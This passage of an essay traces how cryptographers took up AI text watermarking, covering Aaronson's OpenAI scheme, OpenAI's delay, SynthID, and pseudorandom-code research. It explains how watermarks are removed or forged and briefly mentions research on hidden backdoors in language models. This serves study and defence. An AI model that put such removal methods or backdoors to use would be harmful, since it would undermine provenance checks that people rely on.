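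### Removing or forging it

Because the score is a sum over short strings, moving paragraphs around barely affects it, and scattered edits only weaken it. In the coin-flip example, if someone replaces every tenth token, each replacement spoils five of the five-token strings. Half of the strings survive, and the gap falls from 5 standard deviations to 2.5. Shorter strings would survive editing better, but the model would then favour the same words so often that people might notice.

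Aaronson had no way to stop a student from getting around the watermark by asking for an essay in French and putting it through Google Translate, or by having a weaker model paraphrase it. He told Filan that he could spend five or ten years on watermarking and still not fully solve it.

He also discussed whether to publish the key. Publishing it would let anyone check a text without going through OpenAI, but a cheat could keep editing until the detector stopped responding, and an enemy of the company could write something vile and add OpenAI's watermark. He wanted a public key for detection and a private one for marking, but didn't know how to build that. He also didn't know how to put a watermark into the weights of a model that anyone can download, since his own scheme sits outside the model, in the software that picks the tokens. University cryptographers soon took up both problems. Fairoze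 and colleagues' publicly detectable watermark, mentioned earlier, was an answer to the first.

### Why OpenAI held it back

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, had built a working prototype by early 2023. Aaronson's one-year leave was ending, and he didn't yet know whether he could continue. He ended up staying for two years. In *Neurocryptography*, a public lecture at Stanford that October, Aaronson (2023) was still describing the technical, conceptual and social obstacles to deploying such tools.

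Sutskever and Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Six months earlier, Sutskever had taken part in the failed attempt to remove the company's chief executive. Aaronson, a member of the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting it up and merging the parts into other teams. His leave was due to end that summer anyway, and he planned to spend the remaining months getting watermarking closer to deployment. He was encouraged that interest in watermarking had risen inside the company and among legislators.

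That August the Wall Street Journal reported that people at OpenAI had been debating the project for roughly two years, and that the watermark had been ready for about a year. A person familiar with the project, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". The Journal had seen documents about two surveys. In one, which Willison (2024) mentions, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024), nearly a third of ChatGPT users said a detector would put them off.

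OpenAI gave different reasons in public. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), it called its watermarking method highly accurate but trivial for bad actors to circumvent. They could translate the text, have another model reword it, or ask the model to insert a special character between every two words and then delete it. The company also worried that a watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language, and that even a low rate of false positives would add up over a large volume of text. At a rate of 1%, a detector run on a million honest essays would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

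These are real problems, but even a watermark that can be evaded can catch the many students who wouldn't go to the trouble. Aaronson later put more emphasis on business reasons. He said in late 2025 that OpenAI had never deployed his method, and that one of its fears was that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor. A company does take that risk if it watermarks and its competitors don't, so no theorem about the scheme could have changed the decision.

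The law has since reduced that risk. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Anthropic now watermarks text from all Claude models released since that date, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). OpenAI, which had held back Aaronson's scheme, announced on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding tool, over the following weeks, but only in the EU. Developers elsewhere can switch the watermark on for some models.

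OpenAI calls the new method textGrain. According to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* (2026), a secret key influences the choice of words, and the detector needs only the text and the key. Most text watermarks, including Aaronson's, fit that description, so it isn't evidence that textGrain is based on his scheme.

The company's test results, reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026), show that ordinary writing is far from a series of coin flips. With the false positive rate set at 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on subjects like psychology. It caught far fewer in mathematics, where there is less choice of words. Idealised coin-flip text would need only about 64 tokens to reach the gap of roughly four standard deviations required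 for 95% detection at that false positive rate. In a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%.

### SynthID at Google

Google DeepMind published its method for watermarking text earlier, in October 2024, according to Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025). The text version of SynthID, Google's family of watermarks, also uses keyed pseudorandom values to influence how the software picks tokens. It draws several candidates from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament between them, with the pseudorandom values deciding each match. Aaronson considers it extremely similar to his own proposal.

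By August 2026 Google had built SynthID into the systems that run Gemini, its main AI model, and had released the text version as open-source code, according to InfoQ. OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, though not for text. It began adding SynthID to its images in May and to its audio in July, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), and it offers a public tool for checking both. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat SynthID on text in its own tests, but that claim still needs an independent check.

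SynthID shows that a large company could use this kind of watermark in a real product, but it hasn't done much for the teachers who wanted one. In late 2025 people had to apply to Google for access to the detector, and Aaronson complained that the company seldom granted it. OpenAI is likewise limiting its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations for now. Restricting access makes it harder for cheats to test their edits against the detector, but it also prevents most people who receive a suspicious text from checking it.

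### Christ at Google and Barak at OpenAI

Miranda Christ was a doctoral student at Columbia when she worked at Google as a student researcher. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* came out of her stay. She wrote it with Mariana Raykova, who was at Google, and Sam Gunn and Tal Malkin, who were at universities. A Google fellowship supported Gunn.

The four worked on a problem Aaronson had left open, how to put a watermark in the weights of a public model. They add a small random number to each token's *bias*, a setting in the last layer that makes the token slightly more or less likely everywhere. These numbers are the key. To check a text, the key holder adds up the numbers for the distinct tokens in it. The total is near zero for ordinary text but tends to be higher for text from the marked model, because the watermark made tokens with positive numbers more likely.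 Unlike Aaronson's scheme, this one changes the probabilities.

An attacker who has the model can also alter the biases, but doesn't know in which direction the original ones lie. Christ and her co-authors prove that, under certain assumptions, removing the mark from a model with n tokens in its vocabulary requires a change nearly $\sqrt n$ times larger than the change that added it, which should ruin the writing. In experiments on a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the strongest attack brought detection down to 50% only by reducing the quality score to zero out of 100. But many responses contained too few distinct tokens for the theorem to guarantee much.

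The same paper cites two earlier works on watermarks that Christ co-wrote, so Google probably didn't introduce her to the subject. Google may have steered her towards open models, and it gave her a collaborator. She seems to have taken an existing interest to a company, whereas Aaronson found his problem after joining one.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard theorist and one of the inventors of indistinguishability obfuscation, has also worked on safety at OpenAI while remaining a professor. He was there by December 2024, when he was a co-author of the company's paper on *deliberative alignment*, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. That work is experimental, with no adversary in the cryptographer's sense and no proof of security. He had also co-written *Watermarks in the Sand*, which shows that a sufficiently strong attacker can remove any watermark from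 a language model's text. Of the three, Barak moved furthest from theory in his work at a company. His co-authorship doesn't show how much of the deliberative alignment work was his, or whether he would have turned to safety without the job.

### What a company adds, and what it takes

Aaronson didn't need OpenAI's confidential information to design his watermark, because the scheme works with any model that outputs probabilities and its proof treats the model as a black box. He told Filan that other people had independently rediscovered some of the same ideas while he was writing his up. For instance, a University of Maryland group that included the cryptographer Jonathan Katz published its red-and-green watermark in 2023. So text watermarking would have reached cryptographers at about that time even without Aaronson.

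The company gave him mostly time and a reason to think about misuse. He had no teaching, an engineer built his prototype, and he spoke every week with Sutskever, who would praise the watermark and then ask for the complexity-theoretic definition of goodness. Being close to the product may also have helped him see the cheating problem a few months before ChatGPT made it widely known. His time there also influenced his other ideas. By early 2023 he was describing the backdoor as a possible off switch and predicting that hiding and finding backdoors in AI models would make up a large part of cryptography's future.

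Some of the drawbacks of Aaronson's stay were academic. He signed a non-disclosure agreement, but he still described the watermark within about five months, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a blog transcript of a November 2022 talk to a student club. He also meant to write a paper, but later work on watermarks, including Christ's, cites the blog post instead, and Jeremy Goldwasser's *Watermarking Notes* describes the method as unpublished. This matters little for a tenured professor who also presented the method at CRYPTO and the Simons Institute. A student who came back from a company with a blog post and an unused prototype would have a harder time, because hiring committees in theoretical computer science look for conference papers. Christ's stay avoided this problem by producing an ordinary academic paper.

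He didn't teach his quantum information course in Austin that year, and wrote that his biggest hesitation was about the students who had been counting on it. Because he worked remotely, he also saw less of OpenAI than he would have liked.

Some people suspected that OpenAI wanted Aaronson mainly for his name. He raised this himself in 2022, conceding that he couldn't disprove it and that people would have to judge him by his work. Two years later a commenter on his blog suggested that he might be the company's "science project", engineers' slang for work that a firm tolerates to keep senior technical people happy. The unused watermark fits that description fairly well. But OpenAI also had an engineer work on the prototype, commissioned a survey and debated the project for about two years, which suggests that it took the work seriously.

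The leave changed what Aaronson worked on. In May 2024 he called it a huge mistake to have avoided AI safety for 15 years. He said he would redirect part of his academic research to problems shared by theoretical computer science and AI safety, and would recruit students and apply for grants to pursue them. He recruited students and applied for grants after returning to Austin, by which time the team that had hired him no longer existed.

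## What cryptography and theory conferences accepted

Aaronson described his watermark in a blog post, but other researchers soon wrote papers on the problem that theory conferences accepted. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defined what it means for a text watermark to be undetectable to users. Miranda Christ was a doctoral student at Columbia, Sam Gunn was one at Berkeley, and Or Zamir had co-written the 2022 backdoor paper. COLT published their paper in 2024, CRYPTO accepted a sequel by Christ and Gunn the same year, and STOC accepted later papers in this line of work in 2025 and 2026.

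### Watermarks that users can't notice

A patient user could notice a red-and-green watermark from its word frequencies, or Aaronson's from its repeated choices. Christ, Gunn and Zamir knew of his project from the blog, and they wanted a guarantee that would hold even if users provoked such repetitions on purpose. They call a watermark *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm D can tell the marked model from the original, however many prompts it sends and however it adapts them to the answers:

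$$\left|\Pr[D^{\text{original}}=1]-\Pr[D^{\text{marked}}=1]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

The superscripts show which model D is querying, and the right side is a negligible function of the security parameter. This is the attack game from encryption, with two models in place of two messages. An undetectable watermark can't lower the quality of the text by any efficiently computable measure, because D could use that measure to tell the two models apart.

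Two more requirements apply to the detector. It must recognise marked text, provided the model made enough random choices while writing it, and it must almost never flag text written without knowledge of the key. Avoiding false positives was somewhat urgent because newspapers had already reported false accusations against students.

To build such a watermark, the three track how much randomness has gone into the text so far, which they call its *empirical entropy*. A choice between two equally likely tokens adds one bit, and a forced choice adds nothing. The model writes as usual until the text contains so much entropy that the same opening will practically never come up again. The software then feeds that opening into a pseudorandom function with a secret key and uses the results to pick the tokens that follow. Since the openings don't recur, neither do the pseudorandom values. The proof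 that nobody without the key can see a difference assumes only that one-way functions exist. If a prompt has only one sensible answer, the text never gains enough entropy, so the software leaves that answer unmarked.

The detector needs the same opening to recompute the values, so the scheme tolerates cropping but not much editing. For example, if marking started after 128 bits of entropy and each word supplied about one bit, changing every twentieth word would remove the watermark by leaving no intact run of 128 words.

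In the slides for a talk on the paper, Christ, Gunn and Zamir list misinformation, plagiarism and "Pressure from the US government" among the reasons to care. These are worries about people misusing AI, as in the backdoor paper, and the list doesn't mention AI systems that pursue their own goals.

### Codes that look like noise

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) made the watermark survive editing. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. Redundancy is a kind of pattern, which random strings lack, so it isn't obvious that a code could look random. A *pseudorandom code* looks random to people without the key, but the key holder can still recognise a codeword after errors.

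To watermark a response, the software draws a fresh codeword and uses it in place of the random bits that would otherwise determine the wording. Christ and Gunn also treat the text as a string of bits, and bias each bit towards the corresponding bit of the codeword. The detector can then treat the text as a codeword with errors.

The key is a secret list of *parity checks*. Each check names a few positions in the string, and it holds if the bits at those positions include an even number of 1s. To make a codeword, the software picks a random string that satisfies every check and then flips a fraction of its bits at random. The detector counts how many checks hold. In unrelated text, each check holds about half the time. In a codeword where each bit is wrong with probability p, a check on t bits still holds if an even number of those bits are wrong, and this happens with probability

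$$\frac12+\frac{(1-2p)^t}{2}.$$

If each check covers 4 bits and 10% of the bits are wrong, about 70% of the checks hold, since $0.8^4\approx0.41$, compared with 50% for unrelated text. With 10,000 checks, that is about 7,000 against 5,000, and chance would move the second number by only about 50. Christ and Gunn's detector flags a text when the share of failed checks is below $1/2-r^{-1/4}$, where r is the number of checks. In this example the threshold is 40%, and only about 30% of the checks fail.

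Short checks like these are easy for the detector to use, but also easy for an outsider to find. A string of 1,000 bits has about 41 billion sets of four positions, and a computer could test them all against a pile of marked texts. Ten-bit checks are much harder to find, because the string has about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets of ten positions, but only 55% of those checks hold at the same error rate. With 40-bit checks, the share that hold exceeds one half by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Christ and Gunn therefore let the number of bits per check grow with the logarithm of the string's length, which is about as fast as it can grow if the detector is to tolerate a constant share of errors.

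Predictable text contains errors even before anyone edits it. Suppose the model would write a 1 with probability 0.9. To keep that probability, the software can always write 1 when the codeword's bit is 1, and 80% of the time when the bit is 0. The text then agrees with the codeword only 60% of the time. If we treat the disagreements as independent errors, a four-bit check holds 50.08% of the time, barely above chance. Predictable text therefore needs to be much longer before the detector can find anything.

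If the text is long and unpredictable enough, the watermark survives random substitutions at any constant rate below one half. It can also survive random deletions if the text doesn't repeat itself too much. These guarantees assume limited attacks, since anyone who can write equally good text without the model can remove any watermark.

### The assumptions, and a correction from a reviewer

The proof that outsiders can't recognise a codeword relies mainly on the *learning parity with noise* (LPN) assumption. It says that if you take a random codeword from a random linear code and flip a constant fraction of its bits, no efficient algorithm can tell the result from random bits, even given the code. With a random code alone, the company couldn't recognise the codeword either, so the watermark uses the secret checks to let the key holder do so.

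But the hidden checks mean the code isn't quite random, so Christ and Gunn have to show that nobody can detect the difference. They do this in two ways. One assumes that LPN resists even attacks that run for about $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps. The other assumes only that LPN resists polynomial-time attacks, but adds the *planted XOR* assumption, that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random collection of bit strings from one in which every string satisfies the same hidden sparse check.

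An earlier version of the paper used planted XOR with too many strings. An anonymous CRYPTO reviewer pointed out that the assumption was false for that many strings, according to a theorem in another paper. Christ and Gunn had chosen the number to simplify the notation, and they could lower it without losing any results. They also fixed a gap in the proof for long responses, where edits to one block of text might depend on codewords hidden in earlier blocks. CRYPTO is a likely place to find a reviewer who knows the current attacks on planted XOR, though reviewers elsewhere might also have caught the false assumption. This expert review was probably more valuable than the conference's prestige, because the value of the work lies entirely in its proof.

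### Later codes at STOC and elsewhere

Several groups worked on gaps in the new codes. Christ and Gunn had considered errors that fall without regard to the key, but a real attacker could collect many marked texts, or query the detector, before deciding what to change. In a paper at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach conjectured that the original codes would withstand such adaptive attacks. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), co-written by Gunn and presented at STOC in 2025, proved this conjecture. It also combined the two requirements in a single definition, in which an efficient adversary can't tell the real code from one that behaves perfectly. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) builds on these ideal codes, which can tolerate any constant error rate below a quarter.

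*New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024), by Ghentiyala and Guruswami, appeared at RANDOM, a conference on randomness in computation, in 2025. It focuses on codes that carry no message beyond their own presence, which is enough for a watermark. A scheme that flags damaged codewords only slightly more often than random strings can be boosted into a full pseudorandom code.

In *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025) explain why these codes need special assumptions. The natural first attempt fills the codeword with blocks, each containing a random string and the value of a pseudorandom function on that string. The detector looks for a block where the two match. The blocks must be long so that the random strings don't repeat, but a long block will almost certainly contain errors. At a 10% error rate, a 256-bit block survives intact about twice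 in a trillion tries. Garg, Gunn and Wang prove that cleverer constructions fail too. If a code must tolerate a constant rate of errors, nobody can build it from public-key encryption, obfuscation or almost any other general-purpose tool by using that tool as a black box.

Golowich and Moitra (2024) addressed edits chosen by an attacker, including insertions, which shift everything after them. Their code, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, uses a large alphabet, and the resulting watermark needs a lot of entropy in every word. In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) objected that realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word. They also noted that all earlier constructions hide a pattern of logarithmic size, as the parity checks do, which an attacker can search for in far less than exponential time.

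Their replacement starts from a Reed–Solomon code, the kind that protects data on CDs. The software secretly shuffles the positions, secretly relabels the symbols at each position, and adds noise. The *permuted codes conjecture* is that no efficient algorithm can tell the result from random data. All three steps are necessary, because for any two of them the paper gives codes that an attacker can recognise. The paper also shows that the conjecture follows from an earlier one about private information retrieval, looking something up in a database without revealing what you wanted. Both conjectures are recent, so this is weaker support than LPN has.

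In return, the watermark tolerates a constant rate of edits in text with a constant amount of entropy per token, even if the attacker has the detection key. That rate may be tiny, though, because the proven tolerance shrinks roughly as the seventh power of the entropy per token. Halving the entropy divides the tolerance by about 128.

### Letting anyone check

A company could publish its detection key if doing so gave attackers no extra power to remove the watermark. But with many schemes, publishing the key would also allow the forgeries Aaronson had worried about. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* prevents them by hiding a digital signature in the text. In one of the paper's examples, someone wants to check whether AI wrote a summary of their medical records without sending the records to the company. In another, the company is accused in court of generating the text,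 so it shouldn't be the one to test it.

The model writes an opening passage normally, and the software signs a hash of it, a short fingerprint of the words. The software then hides the signature in the text that follows, one bit per block of tokens. It regenerates each block until the block's hash gives the required bit, which takes two tries on average if the model has enough plausible wordings to choose from. An error-correcting code covers the blocks where it doesn't. Anyone with the public key can recover the signature and check it against the opening, but only the company can produce a new signature.

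The signature takes up a lot of text. A signature of, say, 300 bits at ten tokens per bit would fill 3,000 tokens, and the code adds more. The guarantee also requires a long stretch of the text to survive unchanged. In the preprint *Let Watermarks Speak*, Bai (2025) calls the scheme's entropy assumption unrealistic and describes a trick that works against most watermarks without altering a word. For example, someone could present ChatGPT's advice to sear a steak in a hot pan as its answer to a question about a dead pet, and the watermark would correctly confirm that ChatGPT wrote the text.

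### Where the papers appeared

The table lists papers on backdoors or watermarks in AI models from the line of work traced so far. Each paper's venue is recorded in proceedings, a conference programme or a later paper. The table isn't based on a full search of any conference's proceedings, so it can't show how common such papers are or how many the conferences rejected.

| Year | Venue | Field of the venue | Paper | Subject |
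|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FOCS | Theory | Goldwasser and colleagues | Undetectable backdoors |
| 2024 | COLT | Learning theory | Christ, Gunn and Zamir | Undetectable watermarks |
| 2024 | CRYPTO | Cryptography | Christ and Gunn | Pseudorandom codes |
| 2024 | NeurIPS | Machine learning | Golowich and Moitra | Watermarks that survive edits |
| 2025 | IEEE Security and Privacy | Computer security | Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach | Watermarks under adaptive attack |
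| 2025 | STOC | Theory | *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* | Codes under adaptive attack |
| 2025 | RANDOM | Theory | *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* | New assumptions for codes |
| 2026 | STOC | Theory | Christ, Golowich and colleagues | Codes that survive edits |
| 2026 | ICML | Machine learning | Bogdanov and colleagues | Backdoors in deep networks |

(For the 2026 STOC paper, the evidence is STOC's programme, which puts its five authors together in a session called "Pseudorandomness and Encodings".)

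Only one of the nine papers appeared at a cryptography conference. Five went to other theory meetings, counting COLT and RANDOM, and one to a computer security conference. The other two went to machine learning conferences, which are much larger and reach the people who build models.

Experimental work also tends to appear at machine learning venues. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, uses a pseudorandom code to choose the random numbers from which an image generator starts. An image starts from many of these numbers, so it has far more room for a codeword than a paragraph of text. The paper reports that the watermark didn't reduce image quality in tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used generator.

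### Aaronson's plenary and the STOC workshop

In August 2023, a year before CRYPTO accepted Christ and Gunn's paper, Aaronson gave an invited plenary talk there called "Neurocryptography", a title he used again for his Stanford lecture that October. Invited talks don't go through peer review as papers do, but the invitation showed cryptographers that the organisers thought the subject deserved a plenary talk.

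Later papers show little sign of the talk. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* cites it as the source for Aaronson's scheme, but Christ and Gunn cite his 2022 blog post, as do Christ, Golowich and colleagues. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) also cites the post. Four of the people behind the publicly detectable scheme had already combined cryptography with machine learning in 2020, so the talk didn't introduce them to the area. It also can't have prompted the first undetectable watermark, because Christ, Gunn and Zamir had already submitted that work to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, the field's preprint server, on 26 May 2023. The blog post is more likely than the talk to have influenced all of them.

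By 2026 theory conferences were more openly inviting theorists to work on AI safety. At STOC in Salt Lake City that June, Noah Golowich, Allen Liu and Abhishek Shetty ran a three-morning workshop, *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI*. In their announcement, they wrote that generative AI had advanced largely without drawing on the foundations that theorists had built. They listed problems theorists could help with, including verifying that content is AI-generated and aligning AI systems with society's varied preferences. They also listed fields that had already produced practical tools for AI, starting with cryptography.

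The complaint about generative AI is fair as far as building the models goes, but it also works as a recruiting pitch to theorists because it implies that the area is important and that they aren't too late. Golowich had been working on watermarks for at least two years by then, so he was recruiting for a subject he already knew. The workshop took place less than four months ago, so papers that began there haven't had time to go through a conference.

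Getting a workshop into STOC is also much easier than getting a paper in. According to STOC's *TheoryFest 2026 Call for Workshops*, proposals should ideally fit on two pages, and a committee of two, Ryan O'Donnell and Mary Wootters, would answer within a week of the deadline. A workshop is therefore a quick way to test interest, but its acceptance is a weak endorsement. STOC's *Workshops* lists two other weekday workshops on machine learning that year, out of seven, and a Saturday one called "Can AI do Theory?" Two of the three keynote talks listed in STOC's *Keynote Speakers* had titles about AI or machine learning. The third speaker, Yael Kalai, had urged cryptographers to make AI models safe, but her topic was interactive proofs.

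AI was already on the programme in 2024. The blog announcement *Including TheoryFest 2024 in a blended 5-day format* (2024) lists a STOC keynote by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and a workshop on algorithmic problems in language models. The change by 2026 was a workshop with trustworthiness in its title. COLT was moving in the same direction. The call for its 2026 workshop, *Learning in an Agentic World*, lists AI safety among the fields the workshop was meant to bring together.

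### Newcomers and people already at work

Conference acceptance seems to have helped people already working on watermarks more than it drew in new ones. Christ and Gunn posted their first paper more than a year before COLT met. Zamir came to watermarks after co-writing the backdoor paper. In their CRYPTO paper, Christ and Gunn thank him and Yael Kalai for research conversations, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who also co-wrote the backdoor paper, for suggesting a variant of the code. Christ went on to co-write at least four papers on watermarks and the codes behind them, and Gunn at least six. Early acceptances must have made it easier for the two students to continue, but they had chosen the subject before they got any.

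Golowich and Moitra are the clearest newcomers, and they came from learning theory. Their paper appeared on the ePrint Archive on 6 June 2024, more than three weeks before COLT opened in Edmonton and two months before CRYPTO. They took their definition of undetectability from a preprint that had been public for a year. They cite that preprint with the date 2024, so they may have heard that COLT had accepted it, but they can't have learned of it at the conference.

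Venkatesan Guruswami, an expert on error-correcting codes, also entered the field early. Christ and Gunn thank him in their paper, first posted in February 2024, and his paper with Ghentiyala followed that September. He and Gunn were both at Berkeley, so a conversation there would explain his interest at least as well as CRYPTO's influence.

Daniel Wichs, a cryptographer at Northeastern University and NTT Research, is the best candidate for a researcher drawn in by the conferences. He joined the group behind the improved codes in 2025, after papers on the subject had appeared at COLT, CRYPTO and STOC. But he had also worked on private information retrieval, the field whose conjecture the group adapted, so his co-authors may simply have wanted his expertise.

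The conferences changed how researchers could present the topic. The abstract of the 2025 paper introduces pseudorandom codes with "CRYPTO '24" in brackets and refers to the follow-up work as "several works (NeurIPS '24, RANDOM '25, STOC '25)", with no names or titles. The venues serve as credentials. A theorist who read that list would have had little reason to worry that work on watermarks might look unserious.

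### Clean definitions and deployed systems

Christ and Gunn concede that it's unclear whether a watermark needs to be undetectable, since a company could accept a noticeable change in the writing if the writing stayed good. They argue that nobody can measure quality in every situation where people use a language model, but an undetectable watermark preserves it in all of them. This argument is reasonable, though undetectability is also a guarantee that cryptographers can prove, and companies may care more about cost and ease of detection.

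Wang and Shang, who tested their own watermark on two language models, wrote in December 2025 that no undetectable scheme was yet practical. They called Christ and Gunn's model of random errors "clearly unrealistic" and similarly criticized the vocabulary size Golowich and Moitra assumed. Their own paper also treats practicality and provable undetectability separately, with one scheme that runs efficiently and another, theoretical scheme with a proof of undetectability.

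The theorists were working on some of these complaints themselves. The 2025 codes drop both assumptions, since they work with a two-letter alphabet and allow an attacker to choose the edits. A preference for clean definitions helped, because an unrealistic assumption stated in a theorem is an obvious target for the next paper. But the next paper may be about the code rather than the watermark, and a theorist could contribute to this line of work for years without thinking about how anyone uses a language model. The abstract of Garg and colleagues' paper doesn't mention AI, and the introduction covers the connection in a couple of sentences.

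A scheme whose security grows with the size of the key can also be weak at the sizes people use. In the most robust version of the image watermark, each parity check involves only three positions. Christ, Golowich and colleagues note that an attacker could try every set of three, find the checks that hold unusually often in watermarked images, and recover the key.

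## The Simons Institute's language model program and workshops

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley can bring theorists together for a whole semester, rather than the few days of a conference, which gives cryptographers time to learn a new subject and people to learn it from. The institute's director, Shafi Goldwasser, also had an obvious interest in AI, having co-written the 2022 backdoor paper. Between August 2023 and April 2025, the institute held three workshops on language models that dealt at least partly with AI safety.

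### Who stays there, and who picks the subject

Most of the institute's activity each semester centres on a few research programs. Each attracts about sixty long-term participants, from graduate students to senior scientists, according to the *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowship*, a 2016 call for applicants. Fellows are usually early in their careers, while long-term visitors are active researchers past the postdoctoral stage. The older *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowship Call for Applications* offered about 25 fellowships for 2014–15 to people within six years of their doctorate, and allowed those with a postdoctoral job elsewhere to come for one semester.

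Many more people come only for a workshop or watch one from home. The institute streams its workshops live and posts the recordings on a YouTube channel, which had 68,700 subscribers according to Let's Play Index's *Foundations 1* (2025).

Applicants choose among topics that others have already fixed. For instance, the Simons Institute (2025) had already settled on both autumn 2026 programs when it invited applications for that semester. A program's organisers, many of them professors at other universities, have far more influence than applicants, so it matters whether any organisers are cryptographers. UCNI, a University of California research initiative, describes how the organisers of a 2025 cryptography program worked with the institute's leadership to assemble more than 50 researchers.

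### Aaronson's talk in August 2023

The institute held its workshop on large language models and transformers (the type of neural network most such models use) on 14–18 August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out. The blog Nuit Blanche (2023) reprinted the programme, which lists 24 talks with a named speaker.

None of the 24 speakers was a cryptographer by the definition used here, though Goldwasser moderated a panel. The definition covers people who, in a main part of their published research, define security mathematically or prove it from assumptions about hard problems. It excludes complexity and learning theorists who have worked on watermarks, such as Scott Aaronson and Noah Golowich, and researchers who attack or defend AI systems mainly by experiment.

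Most of the talks were about how language models work or what they can do. Three were more clearly about safety. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind asked whether models trained to behave well still do so under attack, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center spoke on formalising explanations of what a neural network does, and Aaronson spoke on watermarking. Adam Kalai, then at Microsoft, spoke about programming puzzles. He later worked at OpenAI, where he tried to interest cryptographers in AI safety.

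Aaronson's talk lasted 75 minutes. According to Class Central's *Watermarking of Large Language Models*, he presented the scheme he had devised at OpenAI, reviewed a year of others' research, and compared several ways of detecting AI-written text. He also covered the obstacles to deployment and the unsolved problem of making a watermark survive translation or paraphrase. The talk would have given theorists in the audience a well-defined open problem, and theorists usually take up new subjects through such problems.

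Aaronson had addressed an audience interested in safety before he spoke at the institute. In February 2023, he and Christiano both spoke at a two-day alignment workshop, whose programme appears in *Alignment Workshop Talks*. Aaronson spoke about cryptographic backdoors in language models.

Gu and colleagues, the Stanford machine learning group mentioned earlier, cite the recording, and Jeremy Goldwasser refers readers of his notes to a "Simons Talk", but neither work is about cryptography. Cryptographers mostly cite the speaker's blog post instead, so the known citations of the talk are better evidence that it reached machine learning researchers than that it reached cryptographers.

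### The 2024–25 program

The institute followed the workshop with a year-long program on language models and transformers, starting in autumn 2024. For the spring semester it worked with IVADO, a Montreal-based AI research consortium. IVADO's *Large Language Models and Transformers* (2024) describes the aim as exploring the revolution in the field "through a broad lens". Most of its questions are scientific, including what language models imply for theories of grammar and the brain, how to train them with less computation, and why larger models acquire new skills. It presents alignment, trust and security as practical questions.

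Two of the program's eight organisers, Goldwasser and Boaz Barak, were cryptographers, and both had already worked on backdoors or watermarks. In his December 2023 talk *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Barak (2023) presented his result on removing watermarks but said that watermarks too weak to stop every attacker could still be useful. Goldwasser (2024) discussed backdoors and how to mitigate them in *On Trust*, a May 2024 talk at OpenAI's forum.

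Cryptography had little to do with two of the three workshops in spring 2025. One, described in IVADO's *LLMs, Cognitive Science, Linguistics, and Neuroscience*, compared language models with human minds. The other, described in IVADO's *The Future of Language Models and Transformers*, was about what might come after the current way of training models on huge amounts of data. No cryptographer organised either. Class Central's *LLM Safety, Alignment, and Generalization* describes a lecture, probably from the program's opening boot camp, on ruling out catastrophic harm from capable models. The speaker argued that developers would need to make a positive case that a model is safe.

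### Watermarks, backdoors and copyright in autumn 2024

The autumn workshop "Alignment, Trust, Watermarking, and Copyright Issues in LLMs" was closer to cryptographers' interests. Class Central, a catalogue of online lectures, lists ten talks that are definitely or probably from the workshop. Two of the ten speakers, Aloni Cohen of the University of Chicago and Miranda Christ, were cryptographers by the rule above. The workshop may have had other talks, so two is a minimum.

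The workshop gave Christ and Golowich a chance to explain finished work to people who cared about its application. Christ presented the pseudorandom codes from her CRYPTO paper with Sam Gunn, according to Class Central's *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes with Applications to Watermarking Generative AI*. Golowich described the codes from his work with Ankur Moitra, as Class Central's *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks* shows.

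This time Aaronson gave a shorter, 21-minute talk on the technical and political barriers to deploying watermarks, according to Class Central's *Watermarking LLM Outputs*. By then he had finished his leave at OpenAI.

Cohen's talk was about copyright, which is only loosely connected to AI safety, but it shows why a cryptographer might come to such a workshop. A company would like a guarantee that its model won't reproduce protected works. In 2023 Barak and two colleagues had proposed one called *near access-freeness*. Roughly, it requires that for any copyrighted work, the model's output be distributed much like the output of a model that never had access to that work. Cryptographers define secure encryption with a similar comparison of distributions.

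According to Class Central's *Differential Privacy in the Clean Room*, Cohen discussed the definition's shortcomings and looked instead to *differential privacy*, which restricts how much any single piece of training data can affect the output. He related this to the "clean room", a legal precaution in which people develop something without having seen the work they might be accused of copying.

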